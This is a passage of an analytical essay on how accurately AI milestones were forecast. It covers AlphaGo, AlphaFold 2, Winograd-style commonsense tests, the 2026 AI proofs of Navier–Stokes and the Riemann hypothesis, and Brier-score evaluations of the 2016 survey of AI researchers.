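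Forecasts also depend heavily on which trend is extrapolated. In 2008 the computer scientist Bob Hearn extrapolated from hardware alone. Doubling the computing power of MoGo, then a leading program, let it beat the original version 63% of the time, an improvement of about half a stone. A full stone therefore needed four times the power, or about four years of hardware progress. MoGo was about eight stones weaker than a strong professional, so closing the gap would take 32 years. Hearn posted the figure to a mailing list of Go programmers in early 2009 and asked where he had gone wrong, since ten years seemed more reasonable to him. He guessed that better algorithms might save a decade. The gap closed in under eight years, because the trend in playing strength reflected better algorithms and larger teams as well as faster chips.

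AlphaGo arrived very early by most of the expert forecasts, with ratios as low as 0.10, but nearly on time by the trend in playing strength, with ratios between 0.5 and 1.25. This weakens Go as evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI. It shows that experts who rely on intuition can predict a milestone much too late, but a forecast that extended the measured trend would have needed little correction.

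### Hardware, staff and data

AlphaGo beat the 2014 trend by two years, but even that lead may not reflect better algorithms. Brundage argues that DeepMind put far more into the problem than anyone had before, and that a fair comparison should account for this.

Hardware is the largest part of Brundage's case. At one public event in November 2014, the programs ran on two-core laptops, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. DeepMind's own tests showed that changing the hardware alone moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. The team had 15 to 20 people, while individuals, pairs or university groups had written most earlier programs. DeepMind also had a large collection of games from a Go server to train on. Neural networks were already improving rival programs. A Facebook program had gained two or three dan within a few months, and a new version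 of Zen briefly reached 7-dan in January 2016. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend set by small teams, but that it was unclear whether AlphaGo was ahead of a trend adjusted for effort.

Training on human games turned out to be unnecessary. According to *Computer Go*, DeepMind revealed a version in October 2017 that had learned only by playing itself and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie. Hardware can't fully explain AlphaGo's lead over other programs, because AlphaGo running on a single machine lost only one of 500 games against the other leading programs. But Brundage was right that nobody had tested those programs on equal hardware, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from better methods.

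These adjustments are difficult to use in a forecast because someone predicting in 2012 would have had to foresee that a rich company would take up Go at all. Levy says he missed exactly this, as he had not expected Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, to pursue the game. A trend measured on small teams leaves out that kind of decision, so extrapolating it can underestimate later progress even when the trend describes past progress accurately.

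Brundage later had the same problem with his own forecasts. In early 2017 he extended the trend in AI scores on Atari games and predicted that the best median score would reach 400–500% of a human tester's by the end of the year. The result was 434%, but in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) he points out that the winning system used far more computing power than earlier ones. With comparable resources, the best score was about 223%. He also found that his forecasts were more accurate when he could extrapolate from numbers than when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts.

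### Hsu's right date and wrong method

Hsu's date was right, but he was wrong about the method. According to *The Mystery of Go*, he thought Monte Carlo methods would not "play a significant role" in beating the best players, but AlphaGo depended on them. He also planned to search a million times as many positions per second as Deep Blue. Silver and Hassabis say AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, so by these figures Hsu overestimated the search required by a factor of about a billion.

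He may just have been lucky. But his date depended on computers becoming much more powerful and on somebody building a large machine for Go, and both happened.

Levy was right that Go masters couldn't explain their judgement to programmers, but AlphaGo learned from their games instead. Both men had based their forecasts on the method they expected programmers to use. Extending the trend in playing strength did not require guessing the method, and that trend had already continued through the switch from hand-written knowledge to Monte Carlo search.

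## Protein structure and commonsense language tests

Extending the trend in the strength of Go programs would have given about the right date for AlphaGo's win. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was further ahead of its trend. In 2020 it predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them, but hardly anyone had written down a forecast of when this would happen. Dated forecasts are just as scarce for the tests of common sense in language on which AI systems began to score well in 2019, and it is also unclear what those scores meant.

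### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the sequence of amino acids from a gene, but measuring the shape can take months of laboratory work. According to NIGMS, a public research funder in the United States, scientists have spent nearly 50 years trying to predict the shape from the sequence.

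Since 1994, a biennial contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has measured progress in predicting protein shapes. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi explains in *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019) that the organisers give competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so a program can't do well by having seen the answers. Some targets resemble proteins with known shapes, but the hardest ones, in a category called free modelling, do not.

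To score a prediction, the assessors lay it over the real structure as closely as possible. They then calculate the percentage of the chain's α-carbons, one in each amino acid, that lie within a set distance of their true positions. They do this for four distances, which VIB, a Belgian life-science institute, lists as 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score, called GDT_TS, is the average of the four percentages. If 40% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 75. In his blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi says that random predictions score about 20, those with roughly the right overall shape about 50, and those with an accurate overall shape about 70. A prediction scores above 90 only if the small details are right too.

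### Scores before and after AlphaFold

| Round | Best score, hardest targets | Best score, all targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | – | about 60 |
| 2016 | about 40 | about 60 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | about 58 | – |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87.0 | 92.4 |

The early figures are rough. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* puts the winning score at around 60 in 2002, apparently for all targets, and reports that it then stagnated. The 40 and 58 come from a personal blog post about AlQuraishi's results, automatic-ally's *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018). But the long plateau is not in doubt. AlQuraishi describes a decade of almost no progress on the hardest targets, and Crow's *Go with the fold* reports that the organisers nearly abandoned the contest before 2014.

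Evolutionary data ended the plateau. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. A program can compare related proteins from many species, find positions that change together, and infer which parts of the chain touch. According to CASP, the share of the best program's predicted contacts that were real rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016. By then, anyone following the field closely could see that progress had resumed.

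The first AlphaFold estimated how far apart each pair of amino acids was likely to be, instead of only whether they touched. It turned these estimates into a smooth energy function and adjusted the chain until the energy was as low as possible. AlphaFold 2 worked directly on the sequences of related proteins and processed them repeatedly as its estimate of the structure improved. DeepMind trained the whole system together to produce the final shape. AlphaFold 2 gave the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets in 2020, and CASP's organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains.

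### The forecasts that exist

No forecast from before 2018 seems to give a date for solving protein structure prediction. Crow's undated article reports that some researchers expected a solution "pretty soon", which is too vague to score. The best dated forecast is in AlQuraishi's blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, published in December 2018, just after the first AlphaFold. He wrote that if the trend including AlphaFold continued, the average score on the hardest targets might reach about 85 in two more rounds of CASP, or four years. In a revised version published in May 2019, he changed this to about five years.

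Extrapolating the pre-AlphaFold trend gives another forecast, though only in hindsight. AlphaFold's gain of about 18 points in 2018 was 1.8 times the recent average, which was therefore about 10 points a round. At that rate, the best score would have risen from 40 in 2016 to above 85 in the 2026 round.

| Forecast | Made | Target | Years forecast | Years taken | Arrival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
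| Recent trend, extended | 2016 | 85 on hardest targets | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| AlQuraishi, blog post | December 2018 | 85 on hardest targets | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| AlQuraishi, journal letter | May 2019 | 85 on hardest targets | 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| AlQuraishi, as recalled in 2020 | 2018 | Above 90 on most targets | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

All four ratios are well below 1, whereas the trend in Go gave ratios close to 1. Extrapolation did badly here partly because the 2016 trend rests on only two rounds of progress after a flat decade. A forecaster who had fitted a trend to the whole period would have expected an even later date.

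The ratios are only approximate. AlQuraishi's forecast was conditional, and he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, so his own median may have been later than four years. The contest is held only every other year, so the ratio for a four-year forecast could hardly fall between 0.5 and 1. The ratios also depend on the choice of milestone. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, who organised the 2018 contest, judged in their report on it that the new methods already "essentially solve" the overall shape of single proteins when enough related sequences are known. If that is the milestone, it had arrived before AlQuraishi made his forecast.

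The rest of the evidence is surprise expressed afterwards. AlQuraishi, a well-informed witness, called AlphaFold 2's accuracy "thoroughly shocking", but that remark can't be scored as a forecast because it includes no date or probability. People may also recall their forecasts inaccurately. In 2020 AlQuraishi recalled having expected scores above 90 only in the late 2020s. He had never written that expectation down, and it makes the miss look more than twice as large as his published forecast does. He also described the published forecast as a score between 70 and 90, though his original figure was about 85. At the time, people on Twitter were citing the post with that published forecast as proof that he had been right.

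His forecast may well have been right for the rest of the field. He had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and he thought the second-best group's results in 2020 were consistent with that. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms, so he was wrong mostly about DeepMind. In 2018 he had warned against expecting a second leap like the first, because DeepMind could join the field only once.

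Forecasters later made the opposite mistake. In Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), they gave a 90% chance that a company owned by Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, would win in 2022. None did, because DeepMind didn't enter. As with Go, the forecast's accuracy depended on what one company chose to work on.

### What AlphaFold 2 left unsolved

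AlphaFold 2 predicts one stable shape for one protein chain, using related sequences. But many proteins function as complexes of several chains, or change shape as they work. AlphaFold 2 also doesn't show how a chain folds into its final shape. Only five of its 93 predictions in the 2020 contest scored below 70, and three of those were for chains that belong to complexes. AlQuraishi thought complexes were now an engineering problem, but that explaining the folding process might take five years or a hundred.

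Six years later, much of that list is still unsolved. Deep learning now dominates most areas, and *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych and Moult, 2025) says that assessments mostly focus on how close the field is to not needing experiments. But in its description of the 2026 round, CASP says that predictions of complexes, though much improved, are still less accurate than those of single proteins. The organisers also made proteins with several shapes a major area of expansion.

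The effect on medicine is harder to judge. Knowing a protein's structure is only an early step towards a drug, and *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, a 2024 article reposted by Fudan University, describes a continuing dispute over how much AlphaFold has helped. A scorer should therefore count predicting the structure of single chains as an early arrival and the other items on the list as pending.

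### Winograd schemas

Nobody seriously disputes that the protein scores measured the ability to predict structure. Tests of common sense have been less reliable. The best known uses Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences where changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. People see this at once because they know how objects fit into containers.

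The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such sentences in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how Levesque and his colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts. Each question uses one sentence of a pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right half the time. They also excluded pairs that a program could solve from the meaning of single words. For example, a sentence about women and pills can't depend on the word "pregnant", because pills are never pregnant, and a sentence about a racing car and a school bus can't depend on "fast", because "fast" so often appears near "racing car". The designers expected that, without these clues, a program would need real knowledge of the world.

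For several years, programs did poorly on the test. The only contest, in July 2016, had four entrants, and the best answered 58% of the first-round questions correctly (NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*), not much better than chance. In 2018, systems based on BERT, a language model from Google, did no better on a reworked version than a program that always gave the most common answer. Then in May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on 273 of the original sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Both used neural networks trained on large amounts of ordinary text, with extra training on pronoun problems.

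Even 90.1% fell short of Levesque's standard, since he held that only a score close to 100% would show human-level ability. Scores still rose quickly, by more than 17 points in the six months from May 2019. A forecaster extending the trend in 2018 would have missed this gain, because there had been almost no progress by then.

It is unclear whether anyone forecast too late a date for this milestone. The designers thought the test far beyond the technology of the day, but they named no year. The sceptics whom Kocijan and colleagues quote mostly predicted that programs would succeed. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that engineers would find "clever tricks" to solve the sentences without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later the researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably do it. Vid Kocijan,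 who built the 72.5% system, was a graduate student at the time. These predictions were accurate about how programs would pass the test, but they did not include a date.

The one numerical forecast is of little use. In *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema*, Anthony (2018) asked Metaculus users in June 2018 to predict the best score in a future contest. Their forecast of 88.7% seems to date from May 2020, when the question closed, six months after a system had reached 90.1%. The question resolved as ambiguous. Usable forecasts for language tests, such as those for MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions on long reading passages), date from 2021 onwards.

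### SWAG, HellaSwag and WinoGrande

Researchers wrote the original Winograd sentences by hand, at about three an hour, so the test stayed small. From 2018, other groups built much larger tests. In SWAG, a program reads the start of an everyday scene and chooses the most plausible of four continuations. A language model wrote the wrong continuations, and the designers kept those that were hard for simpler programs to spot. HellaSwag uses the same format, but stronger models wrote and filtered the wrong answers. WinoGrande consists of about 44,000 problems in the style of Winograd schemas. Paid online workers wrote the problems, and an algorithm then removed those that could be solved through word associations.

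| Test | Released | People | Best program at release | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | August 2018 | 88% | 59% | 86%, October 2018 |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | over 95% | under 48% | 95%, March 2023 |
| WinoGrande | July 2019 | 94% | 79% | 87.5%, March 2023 |

The designers presented these tests as hard for machines but did not forecast when machines would pass them, so we can't calculate an arrival ratio from the rapid gains. BERT came within two points of human accuracy on SWAG two months after the test was released. This is less impressive than it sounds, because BERT was already nearly finished when SWAG appeared, and SWAG's designers had filtered the questions to be hard for weaker programs.

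### Did the programs have common sense?

The main objection to all these scores is that they came partly from dataset artefacts, which are accidental patterns in the questions that give the answers away. SWAG had many of them. The HellaSwag paper reports that BERT still chose the right continuation about 75% of the time when it saw only SWAG's four options and not the start of the scene, compared with 25% for guessing. It had learned to recognise the machine-written wrong answers. BERT scored below 48% on HellaSwag, which was built to remove this clue.

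Winograd schemas have artefacts too, despite the precautions. The system that scored 90.1% on the original sentences scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, although WinoGrande is also somewhat harder for people. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues used a stricter score that counted a schema as solved only if the program got both of its sentences right. Under this score, a program that always picks the same noun gets zero instead of 50%. They found that popular language models did no better than chance on this measure without special training on such problems, and concluded that most of the progress came from that training.

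The sceptics were largely right in 2019, but artefacts can't explain all the later results. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag and 87.5% on WinoGrande when given only a handful of examples, with no special training on either test. The questions had been online for years, though, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data. One could reasonably say that AI acquired this kind of common sense in 2019, 2023 or later, depending on how strict one is.

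*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 new questions, most of which the team keeps private. They cover much more than common sense, and more than half include a picture; one asks how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The team kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, and each question was one that at least one recent model had got wrong.

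The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues required a model to get all four variants right on four tries each. Some drop is expected because this test requires 16 correct answers. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97^16), so the five models were more consistent than their single-try accuracy suggests.

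The 86% should also be compared with the human results. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, less than the best models did. Nobody tested whether people were consistent across the variants, but if their errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get four questions in a row right about 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues are right that small error rates matter when software runs unattended. But their results are much weaker evidence that the best models lack common sense, especially as 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which Winograd schemas don't involve.

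In 8% of the wrong answers, a model still accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. This resembles the behaviour Hofstadter described, but it is now an occasional fault in systems that usually answer correctly.

### How strong the two cases are

AlphaFold 2 is fairly good evidence of a forecasting error. The contest was blind, the result was clear, and a leading expert had predicted in writing a wait about twice as long as the actual one. But that is only one expert's conditional forecast, made after the first AlphaFold, and no comparable evidence shows what the field as a whole expected. I would list AlphaFold 2 as a single early arrival with a ratio of about 0.5, and leave out the forecast reported from memory, which gives 0.2.

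The commonsense tests are poor evidence of a forecasting error. Their designers were wrong about what a program would need to pass, but nobody seems to have published a date that turned out to be wrong. The tests therefore don't belong in a calculation of how early AI milestones arrive. They are more useful as a reason to check whether a program can still do the task with new questions before counting a high score as a milestone reached.

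## Research mathematics: distant forecasts and the results of 2026

Unlike the commonsense tests, research mathematics has had dated forecasts since 2016, most of them decades away. Almost all were much too late. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. How late the forecasts were depends on the question, because some forecasters were predicting when AI would do the work alone and others when it would help a person.

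### What the forecasters were dating

Two of the 32 milestones in the 2016 ESPAI concern advanced mathematics. One is to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students whose problems are very hard but have known solutions. The other is to propose and prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously". Grace and colleagues found combined forecasts of 33.8 years for the Putnam, or about 2050, and 43.4 years for the theorems, or late 2059, which was the most distant forecast on the list. Only 45 people answered the first question and 31 the second, and they were machine-learning researchers, not mathematicians.

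The 2023 survey kept both items and added a third, in which an AI has to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, "without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues report that researchers expected the Putnam milestone within ten years, publishable theorems in 22 years and the unsolved problem in 27, or about 2050. Researchers expected a machine to install the wiring in a new house ten years before AI solved the unsolved problem. Of the survey's 39 tasks, publishable theorems and the unsolved problem had the most distant forecasts.

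The date Todd cites from the December 2024 survey, about 2054, was no earlier than the previous forecast, despite a year of further progress in AI. However, the organisers may have combined the answers differently each time.

LEAP's 2025 question was easier in that AI could either solve a problem or "substantially assist" in solving it, but harder in that only a Millennium problem would count. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 10% chance of this by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Linear interpolation between the 2030 and 2040 figures gives 50% in about 2038. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so specialists had no visible advantage on this question. The experts disagreed widely, however. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

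Todd, who was on the panel, put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7%.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth or can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that it can break down. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

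According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, using a model the company had not released. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that this took 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of agent work, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent.

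This fits the 2023 survey item well if "direction" meant setting the task and not supplying mathematical ideas. A dispute over credit makes the fit less certain. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had used leaked details of their research. OpenAI denies seeing their unpublished work. If the allegation is true, an important idea came from outside OpenAI, and it is unclear whether the agents solved the problem "without more input from humans". The result would still meet LEAP's wording, which allows AI to assist.

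The dispute probably makes little difference to the date. The survey item accepts any long-standing problem of the kind listed, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. If AI solved at least one suitable problem among these without human help, the milestone arrived at most about a month later than September. Todd also points out that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years, but the survey item requires solving a problem, not winning the prize, so the scorer should use the date of the proof.

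### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. It implies that the standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a large number has about the smallest error it could have. Mathematicians had already published thousands of theorems that depend on the hypothesis.

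Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

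Claude's part included at least one central idea. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the argument descends from Stepanov's method, which proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. That method uses polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity, meaning zeros that are repeated many times. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, so Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The length of the chain grows in proportion to the square root of the range of primes.

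So Claude contributed new mathematics as well as technical work, but a specialist chose the direction. The proof clearly meets LEAP's wording, but not the survey's, because Alpöge kept providing input.

Alpöge released no paper, only Lean code: 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to read the code to know that the conclusion follows. People do have to make sure that the conclusion is the right one. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

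1. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

### How early the results came

The table uses September 2026 for the first unsolved problem and November 2026 for the Riemann hypothesis.

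| Forecast | Made | Milestone | Years forecast | Years taken | Arrival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Mid-2016 | Publishable theorems | 43.4 | 10.3, if reached | 0.24 |
| ESPAI | Autumn 2023 | Publishable theorems | 22 | 3.0, if reached | 0.14 |
| ESPAI | Autumn 2023 | Long-unsolved problem | 27 | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| ESPAI | December 2024 | Long-unsolved problem | about 29 | 1.7 | 0.06 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | Solve or assist with a Millennium problem | about 12 | about 1 | about 0.1 |
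| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | 14 or more | 0.35 | 0.03 or less |

The first two rows are conditional because the wording is so strict. The theorem milestone requires AI to come up with publishable theorems and prove them "routinely". With hundreds of open problems solved by October, it is easy to accept that AI meets the proof requirement, but people had stated both the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis long before AI solved them. A strict scorer would leave this milestone pending until it is clear that AI is also choosing its own theorems. The researchers had expected the opposite order, with routine publishable theorems arriving five years before the solution of a famous problem.

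The Putnam milestone isn't in the table because solving a research problem doesn't show how an AI would do against the best students in a contest. If AI reached it before the end of 2026, the arrival ratio from the 2016 forecast would be 0.31 or less.

The Metaculus figure needs the most careful interpretation. Mowshowitz reports that in July 2026 the site's users still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in the 2040s, and that their forecast was 2035 just before the announcement. Many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, as Mowshowitz notes, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. The arrival ratio is also a poor measure for a forecast made so close to the event. Someone who forecasts every week until a surprise happens will always end with a ratio near zero, so the older forecasts in the table are a fairer test.

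Claude's forecast was even worse. It gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being proved within 40 days. The Metaculus users' median of 2035 would imply about 0.8% for the same period, assuming a constant yearly chance, so Claude's estimate was less than a tenth of theirs. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was to ignore the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed.

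The more uncertain the forecasters were, the less these results count against them. On the lognormal curve used earlier, with a spread of 1, a milestone should arrive with a ratio of 0.06 or less about once in 400 times. With a spread of 2, which may be more realistic for such a distant event, that rises to about 8% of the time. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, so for them Navier–Stokes was surprising but not absurd. The Riemann hypothesis isn't a second, independent surprise, because the two proofs came within three months of each other and Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October.

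### Why the forecasts were so late

Todd says his forecast was wrong because he didn't expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and because he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Many others probably made the second assumption too. In 2023, the AI researchers expected AI to succeed at the Putnam, where the answers are known, within ten years, but to take 27 years to solve a famous unsolved problem. AI solved one less than three years later.

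The assumption was reasonable, because problem-setters make sure that a contest problem has a solution of manageable length, while an open problem may have none, and the best mathematicians have already tried the obvious approaches. But an AI searches for a proof in much the same way in both cases, and a valid proof is just as easy to recognise when it is new.

Forecasters may also have misread what "solve one" means. If each of six problems has an independent 10% chance of being solved by a given date, the chance that at least one is solved by then is 47%. A respondent who pictured a typical Millennium problem, rather than whichever one turned out to be easiest for AI, would have given far too late a date. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had singled it out in advance as a warning sign. He is right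 that nobody can dismiss it as an easy problem that AI happened to pick. But AI solved it with a specialist's guidance, so the result isn't evidence of what AI can do alone.

The amount of computing was another surprise, as it had been when DeepMind took up Go. A forecaster who imagined one artificial mathematician probably would not have expected a century of agent work in under four days. ESPAI respondents should have considered this possibility, because the survey question was about the best-resourced laboratories.

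Finally, a computer can check a proof, which helps AI in both training and search. In training, a developer can let a model attempt huge numbers of proofs and reinforce whatever led to the valid ones, without human graders. In search, a checker makes rare successes useful by picking out a valid proof from thousands of failures. If 10,000 agents each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a proof, at least one would succeed 63% of the time.

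Checking also stops errors from accumulating. Suppose an AI had a 99.9999% chance of getting each of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas in Alpöge's archive right. It would still have only a 44% chance of getting them all right. With a checker, the AI can find each faulty step and retry it until it passes, so it can build very long arguments even if it is far less reliable than that.

Few people foresaw all this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one who did in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". One correct forecaster, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence that the results were predictable. Forecasters may now overcorrect. In the week after the Riemann proof, the odds on real-money prediction markets that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks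 5% was too low but calls the rise an overreaction.

### Is mathematics a typical case?

Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and nobody has to wait for an experiment or a customer to find out whether an answer is right. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the full proof. A manager may not know for a year whether a hire was a good one, and even then can't see how the other candidate would have done. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of equally fast progress in management.

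Yudkowsky thinks the methods will carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. This is the most important case for AGI dates, but AI research is only partly testable. A researcher can measure whether a new training method improves a benchmark score, but a large training run is expensive and takes weeks, and a better score may not mean a more capable model. I expect AI research to benefit from automatic checking more than most jobs do, but less than mathematics.

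The results remove one common reason for expecting AGI late, the belief that AI can only rework what people already know. If Alpöge's account is right, Claude supplied a central idea that no mathematician had found. Forecasters who relied on that belief should now expect AGI sooner. But those who expect it late because physical work is hard to automate, or because so many tasks lack a clear test, have learned much less from these proofs.

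Some mathematical work, such as explaining a proof, is also hard to check, and it gives a rough idea of how much checking matters. Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the Riemann proof from end to end, and that Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version drafted with Claude, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within two days of the announcement, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. But Rubinstein acknowledges in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and doesn't fully prove any of them.

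So far this fits the view that AI is furthest ahead where a computer can check the work. Shortening the proof, which is easy to check, went quickly. A version with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, appeared on 25 November. There have been only a few weeks to explain the proof, though, and people often take years to digest a major proof. If AI soon becomes as good at explaining proofs and choosing worthwhile questions as it is at proving theorems, automatic checking was less important than it now appears, and mathematics would be a better guide to other intellectual work.

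## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016, scored item by item

The mathematics milestones had some of the most distant dates in the 2016 ESPAI, and progress in AI has made those dates look far too late. The researchers did better on the rest of the list. Two people graded all 32 milestones in 2023, and both found AI had reached about as many as the researchers had expected by then. But when AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions again in 2022, they predicted much slower progress than actually occurred.

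### The 2016 list

Grace and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2016. They invited everyone who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Most respondents were academics, and the median career length among respondents was six years. The survey covered 32 milestones, ranging from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and the combined forecasts put 20 of them within ten years.

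The complete list is better evidence than any single case picked from it. The Python milestone came five years early, but AI was late at the video game Angry Birds. The researchers expected AI to beat the best human players by 2020, and by mid-2023 it still hadn't.

### Levermore's Brier score

Levermore counted 10 arrivals, compared with about 9 expected, but this tests only the total. To test the individual forecasts, he also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone arrived, 0 if not). A milestone that researchers gave a 10% chance adds 0.81 if it arrives and 0.01 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

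Levermore's analysis gives a score of 0.19 in his post on the AI Impacts blog and 0.21 in the copy on the main AI Impacts site (Levermore, 2023). Both versions are dated 1 March 2023 and neither refers to the other, so it is unclear which is later. The 0.21 figure is easier to trust, because applying his rules to the table of forecasts and verdicts published with it gives the same result. The difference is not important, since marking just one of the surprising arrivals as unreached would lower the score to 0.19.

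Levermore then asked how the researchers would have scored if all their dates had been later or earlier. The last column of the table shows scores recalculated by drawing straight lines between the three points researchers gave for each milestone, whereas Levermore rounded down.

| Dates used | Score, 0.19 version | Score, 0.21 version | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
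| As forecast | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The researchers' own dates score best in every column. With straight lines, however, their advantage over the later dates is tiny, so the scores don't rule out that the researchers' dates were somewhat too early overall. The scores are slightly stronger evidence against those dates being much too late.

The researchers had only a slight idea of which milestones would come first. Their Brier score of 0.21 was no better than that of someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 would arrive and so gave each a 31% chance. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, though the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

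The researchers' total was about right because their errors cancelled out. Six milestones arrived that they had given only about a 10% chance, by Levermore's rounding, including writing Python and answering open-ended questions. Four others, three video games and folding laundry, did not arrive even though the researchers had given them at least even odds. Levermore concludes that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

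### Alexander's six early and six late

Alexander compared dates instead of probabilities. He found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling".

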